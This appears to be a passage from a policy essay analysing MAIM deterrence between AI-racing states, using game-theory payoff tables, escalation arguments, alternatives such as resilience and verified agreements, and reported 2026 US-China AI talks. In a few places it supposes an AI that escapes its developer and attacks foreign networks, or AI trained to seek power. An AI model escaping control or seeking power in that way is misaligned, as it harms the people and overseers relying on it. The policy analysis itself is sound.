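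The leader can misread events as well. Large training runs constantly break down without sabotage. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 models, mostly from faulty hardware, according to its 2024 report. Engineers routinely fix nearly all such faults, but a few do serious damage, and a leader that expects sabotage may wrongly suspect it in any of them. If a project has ten serious accidents a year and a rival secretly causes one more failure, a leader that cannot tell them apart and retaliates every time will be wrong ten times out of eleven. If it waits for proof, the saboteur may never face retaliation.

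Each additional rival makes a mistaken attack more likely. If one rival has a 5 per cent chance each year of attacking on false evidence, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in five years is about 23 per cent. With three such rivals acting independently, it is about 54 per cent. Additional rivals also make it more likely that someone stops a real bid for dominance.

A state with a weak AI programme is the hardest to include in a stable standoff. If sabotage delays the United States by six months, China may draw level, but Russia stays far behind both. Delay is worth little to a country that cannot use it to catch up, and only a lasting halt, or a war that ruined both leading programmes, would restore Russia's position. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that Russia might prefer preventive war, and an understanding between the United States and China would therefore not solve that problem unless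 Russia trusted both of them to keep it.

### Whether MAIM has an equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, which the two countries play once, both would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other sabotages it, so both sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that arrive with AGI breakthroughs. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

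Sabotage happens in these games, whereas MAIM works only if it remains a threat. The difference arises because a state under MAIM attacks only a bid for dominance, so a leader can avoid attack by holding back. In Root's opening game, a country gains by sabotaging even a cooperative rival, so restraint does not protect the rival. How well the game describes real governments depends on how large the drawbacks of sabotage are for the saboteur. The apparent lack of sabotage so far suggests that governments either fear the consequences more than the simplest game allows or do not yet care enough about the race.

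The harm from repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by letting players punish a cheat later. One possible explanation comes from the earlier RAND model by Abraham and colleagues: if AGI ends the contest, a country that cheats and wins never faces the punishment. Root's final version gives a more hopeful result. When the game includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems, cooperation on nonproliferation can become worthwhile.

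Some critics claim that MAIM, unlike MAD, has no Nash equilibrium, the type of equilibrium in Abraham and colleagues' model. Taken literally, this is false, because John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium if the players may choose between options at random. Stability depends on whether the equilibrium involves restraint, and a small invented example shows how much this depends on what the rival can see.

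| | Rival leaves the project alone | Rival sabotages it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | Leader 50, rival 50 | Leader 40, rival 40 |
| Leader bids for dominance | Leader 100, rival 0 | Leader 30, rival 40 |

Suppose the rival sees what the leader is doing before it chooses. It sabotages a bid for dominance, because that gives it 40 rather than 0, and leaves a harmless project alone, because that gives it 50 rather than 40. The leader foresees this and holds back, because it gets 50 by doing so and only 30 from a sabotaged bid. This outcome is an equilibrium, and it is the one MAIM's proponents want.

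If the rival has to choose without knowing whether the leader is bidding, no fixed pair of choices is stable. A rival sure that the leader would hold back would stop sabotaging. The leader would then bid, the rival would resume sabotage, and the leader would hold back again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The leader bids one time in five and the rival sabotages five times in six, and neither can do better by changing its rate. Four out of five sabotaged projects are then harmless. The leader's average payoff falls to about 42 and the rival's to 40, when both could have had 50.

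So the critics are right that stable restraint is not guaranteed, but the cause is poor visibility, not the lack of an equilibrium. They also argue that the prize of superintelligence is so large, perhaps infinite, that no threat could outweigh it. The size of the prize makes no difference if the rival sees every bid and its sabotage always works, because the leader never wins the prize, but it matters a great deal if sabotage sometimes fails. With a prize of 100 and a failure rate of one in ten, a visible bid is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30 = 37, and the leader still holds back. With a prize of 1,000, the bid is worth 127, which is enough to make the leader try. An infinite prize would justify any gamble, but by that reasoning the threat of nuclear war could not deter anyone either, so infinity is a poor description of what governments want.

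### When the technology changes

A standoff that works with the data centres and computer security of 2026 may not work with those of 2030. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect state-backed projects to become much harder to hack, partly because they could use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair flaws. Better surveillance could also expose human saboteurs. Cyberattacks may already be a weaker tool than MAIM assumes, since, as they note, states with strong cyber forces have rarely used them to do each other severe damage, even in wartime. If these trends continue, missile strikes would be the only threat rivals could still make.

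Suppose better security removes the option of covert sabotage, leaving only missile strikes from the earlier comparison. In that comparison's invented figures, covert sabotage had a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project at an expected loss of 3, and missiles had a 70 per cent chance at an expected loss of 40, with domination counted as a loss of 100.

| Rival's estimate that the project would yield dominance | Best choice while covert sabotage works | Best choice once it fails |
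|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 15% to 57% | Covert sabotage | Do nothing |
| 57% to 74% | Covert sabotage | Missile strikes |
| Above 74% | Missile strikes | Missile strikes |

Better security therefore stops a moderately worried rival from holding the leader back, but pushes a very worried one towards war. The leader cannot easily tell which kind of rival it faces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that fires on a data centre to keep its threat credible, mistakenly believing that its opponent is training a record-breaking model there. The government might make this mistake because the opponent has begun to hide its work.

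The danger comes from protecting a project against hackers but not against missiles. If dispersal also cut the missiles' chance of success to 35 per cent, a strike could prevent an expected loss of at most 35 but would bring a loss of 40, so even the most alarming estimate would not justify it. But then only its own caution would restrain the leader.

Cheaper training undermines the standoff more gradually. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sabotage cannot stop improvements in algorithms and chips, because these do not depend on any one site, and that developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without giant data centres. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, in about 27 months a site of less than 100 megawatts could do work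 that now needs the full capacity of New Carlisle, about 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI finds sites that small hard to spot. The leaders would still build bigger sites to train better models, but MAIM is concerned with a fixed level of danger, which more countries and companies would be able to reach each year.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence can slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree, since they want only some years to build something better. The dispute is about whether states would use those years, because if the standoff ended with nothing in its place, both sides would have better AI and fear each other just as much.

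AI could also weaken the nuclear deterrents that make both sides cautious. Besides the familiar fear that AI could find submarines, *Against racing to AGI* describes how fast autonomous weapons could threaten the systems that command nuclear forces. A nuclear power that believed a rival had such tools, even mistakenly, would be more likely to launch on an ambiguous warning. Fearon argues that a disarming strike would remain hopelessly uncertain, which is a good reason to expect arsenals to survive, but his argument may not reassure generals enough to make them less wary.

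A standoff that lasts for years might teach AI systems to seek power in general, because states would train them to favour their own side and prevail over rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this risk seriously but point out that states would train their AI to serve their own interests even without a standoff. A slower pace of development would also give researchers more time to learn how to control such systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether this benefit outweighs the risk.

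### Whether small attacks would stay small

Nuclear weapons may make small conflicts more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that if both sides are sure a general war would be suicidal, each can risk provoking the other at lower levels. Later writers called this the stability-instability paradox. MAIM encourages low-level attacks because its escalation ladder begins with espionage and covert sabotage, so its stability depends on what keeps those attacks from escalating.

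Schelling's answer to a related question suggests that nothing can guarantee stability. He asked how a state could credibly threaten a nuclear war that it would never choose to start. His solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the state takes a step that might lead to war through accident, anger or confusion, and dares its rival to share the risk. The step has force because of that risk. He compared the brink less to a cliff edge than to a curved slope, where people can stand with some danger of slipping.

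Sabotaging an AI project makes such a threat whether or not the saboteur intends it. A cyberattack that delays a training run by two months does the leader little harm, but it carries some chance that worse will follow. This helps explain how limited attacks might deter a government that could easily afford the repairs, and it partly answers the objection that sabotage leaves the leader no worse off than halting would. The drawback is that the risk must be real. If each small attack has a 2 per cent chance of leading to war, the twelve two-month delays needed to hold a leader back for two years carry a combined risk of about 22 per cent.

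There is some evidence that the chance of any one attack leading to war is very small. Analysts widely believe that Iran responded to Stuxnet by attacking the computers of the oil company Saudi Aramco and the websites of American banks. These exchanges did not lead to war, and states have hacked one another for many years with similar restraint. But the stakes were far lower than in a contest for permanent dominance, and a government may be less restrained after an attack that it believes will decide its future.

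Malware can also spread beyond its target. In 2017 NotPetya, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage by the American government's estimate. Software that attacked the cooling systems or chips of one AI laboratory could reach hospitals and power stations that used the same equipment, and the victim might then interpret the sabotage as a general attack.

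Escalation can start with people low in a government as well as with its leaders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Kennedy's remark, made when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. Deterrence over AI requires intelligence agencies, armed forces and private companies to share an understanding of what would provoke an attack, and they have had far less practice at this than nuclear commanders. *Against racing to AGI* adds that using AI in military decision-making leaves less time to think, which makes even a direct line between leaders less useful.

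### Does the race cause the danger, or the threat?

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to all these objections that the race itself creates the danger and that MAIM's measures reduce it. The first claim is convincing, since Katzke and Futerman derived the motive for attack from the race alone.

Inspections, regular talks and data centres far from cities reduce the danger whether or not anyone threatens sabotage, so a critic of MAIM can support all of them. But asking states to keep their projects vulnerable and their saboteurs ready prepares each government to attack, gives it hidden access that it may feel pressure to use before losing it, and makes preventive sabotage seem normal. MAIM is more stable than the race only if the caution that the threat produces outweighs those dangers.

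Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that both deterrence and a race make escalation more likely, but say they cannot measure which is worse. They favour further study of deterrence, and think the case for it would be strongest if evidence showed that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance was imminent. Governments would also be most frightened and most likely to err at that point, so any preparations would have to come much earlier.

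### Restraint, resilience and verified agreements

Mazarr bases his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, on the view that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and unevenly, with some fields advancing years before others. If so, no single moment will offer one country absolute power, and the threats that do appear will be separate ones, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI that its makers lose control of. Striking a rival's data centres would not help much against any of them.

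Mazarr's strategy calls for mutual pledges not to attack, steady investment on both sides, and as much intelligence as possible on rival programmes. It also calls for restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that neither country seems intent on subjugating the other. The most important part is resilience, which means hiding, dispersing and protecting AI systems and preparing society to keep working through disruption. Mazarr regards resilience as the equivalent of a secure second strike in nuclear deterrence, because an attacker could not expect any attack to go unpunished.

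This plan is better than MAIM for crisis stability, because a country with a protected project has less reason to panic and its rival has less to gain by striking early. But the plan's elements do not fit together perfectly. If both countries hide their projects, neither will gain the awareness that the plan requires, and each will have to guess what the other has concealed. The plan also depends heavily on gradual progress. If AI began rapidly improving itself, a promise not to attack would be worth little, and resilience would protect the bid for dominance as well as everything else.

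Frelinger and Mueller aim their AGI Rideout strategy at a wider range of futures. Besides a more resilient AI industry, they want the United States to develop ways to counter the military capabilities that AI might give an adversary. A country that could blunt a rival's new weapons would have less to fear from losing the race, and so less reason to start a preventive war. The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it, which makes it easier for a government to adopt than a mutual halt. But it does not address one of the two dangers that motivate MAIM, because being able to withstand a rival's drones does not stop anyone from building an AI that escapes control.

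Verified agreements deal with both fears, if states can make them work. *Against racing to AGI* gives each country a payoff of 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. Under this ranking, a country gains nothing by racing against a restrained rival but loses by holding back against one that races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back gives it a reason to race.

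A penalty for breaking the agreement changes this. If a country that races alone loses *e*, it does better to hold back whenever it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 1/(1 + *e*). That threshold is 50 per cent with a penalty of 1 and 20 per cent with a penalty of 4, so with the larger penalty even governments that trust each other very little could keep the agreement. But the penalty applies only if somebody detects the breach. If inspectors would catch one violation in four, a penalty of 4 deters no better than a certain penalty of 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to outweigh the attraction of dominance.

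Detection is the hard part. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), an article on arms control by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why. Inspectors can easily verify limits on a technology if its military version looks different from its civilian one. If the two look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely, which reveals too many secrets if the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI has both features. Software that designs a better AI model looks much like software that designs anything else, and banks, laboratories and armies use the same models.

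States might get round this by limiting something simpler than a recursion. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapon, so inspectors did not have to count how many each side had, because even one would have been a violation. A ceiling on the size of AI data centres would have a similar advantage, but it would also forbid much harmless work, and states would have to keep lowering it as training became cheaper.

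An agreement of this kind could also make the threat of sabotage less dangerous. Inspectors' findings, or the expulsion of inspectors, would provide a clear signal that MAIM otherwise lacks. A state that acted against a proven violation would also have a better case before other governments than one that acted on secret intelligence. The agreement would have to come first, so that a state could avoid sabotage by keeping to a limit that both sides had accepted.

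### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

The American and Chinese governments took a small step towards such measures in September 2026. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two-day summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments announced a bilateral channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in or by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

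The nearest precedent for a channel to report AI incidents is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Such a channel would help when an accident looks like an attack. If an AI system escaped its developer and began attacking foreign networks, the developer's government could tell the other that no state was behind it. The channel would help less with sabotage, because a saboteur would deny responsibility and a state whose training run had failed would give the denial little weight.

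Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads US relations with China, said in November that an AI dialogue between the two countries had begun and that the governments were setting up a channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could be a first step toward verification, though sharing test methods reveals little about what either country is building.

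Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. If both armies kept to the understanding, they would be less likely to escalate a cyber incident at machine speed, but it does not limit the development of superintelligence.

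Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the AI race, in which "we must stay ahead", and Trump announced "joint guardrails" while repeating that whoever wins the race wins (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such restrictions may preserve the American lead, but they work against Mazarr's aim of keeping either country from falling decisively behind.

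Even the incident channel would lack much of the information it is meant to carry. Lee and Hedlin explain in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that the voluntary accord the companies signed with the White House in September sets no deadlines for reporting. The main federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. China's government has broad powers over its technology companies but divides the supervision of AI among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety. An American or Chinese official might therefore learn of a serious incident from the news, or from the other country, before hearing from the company responsible.
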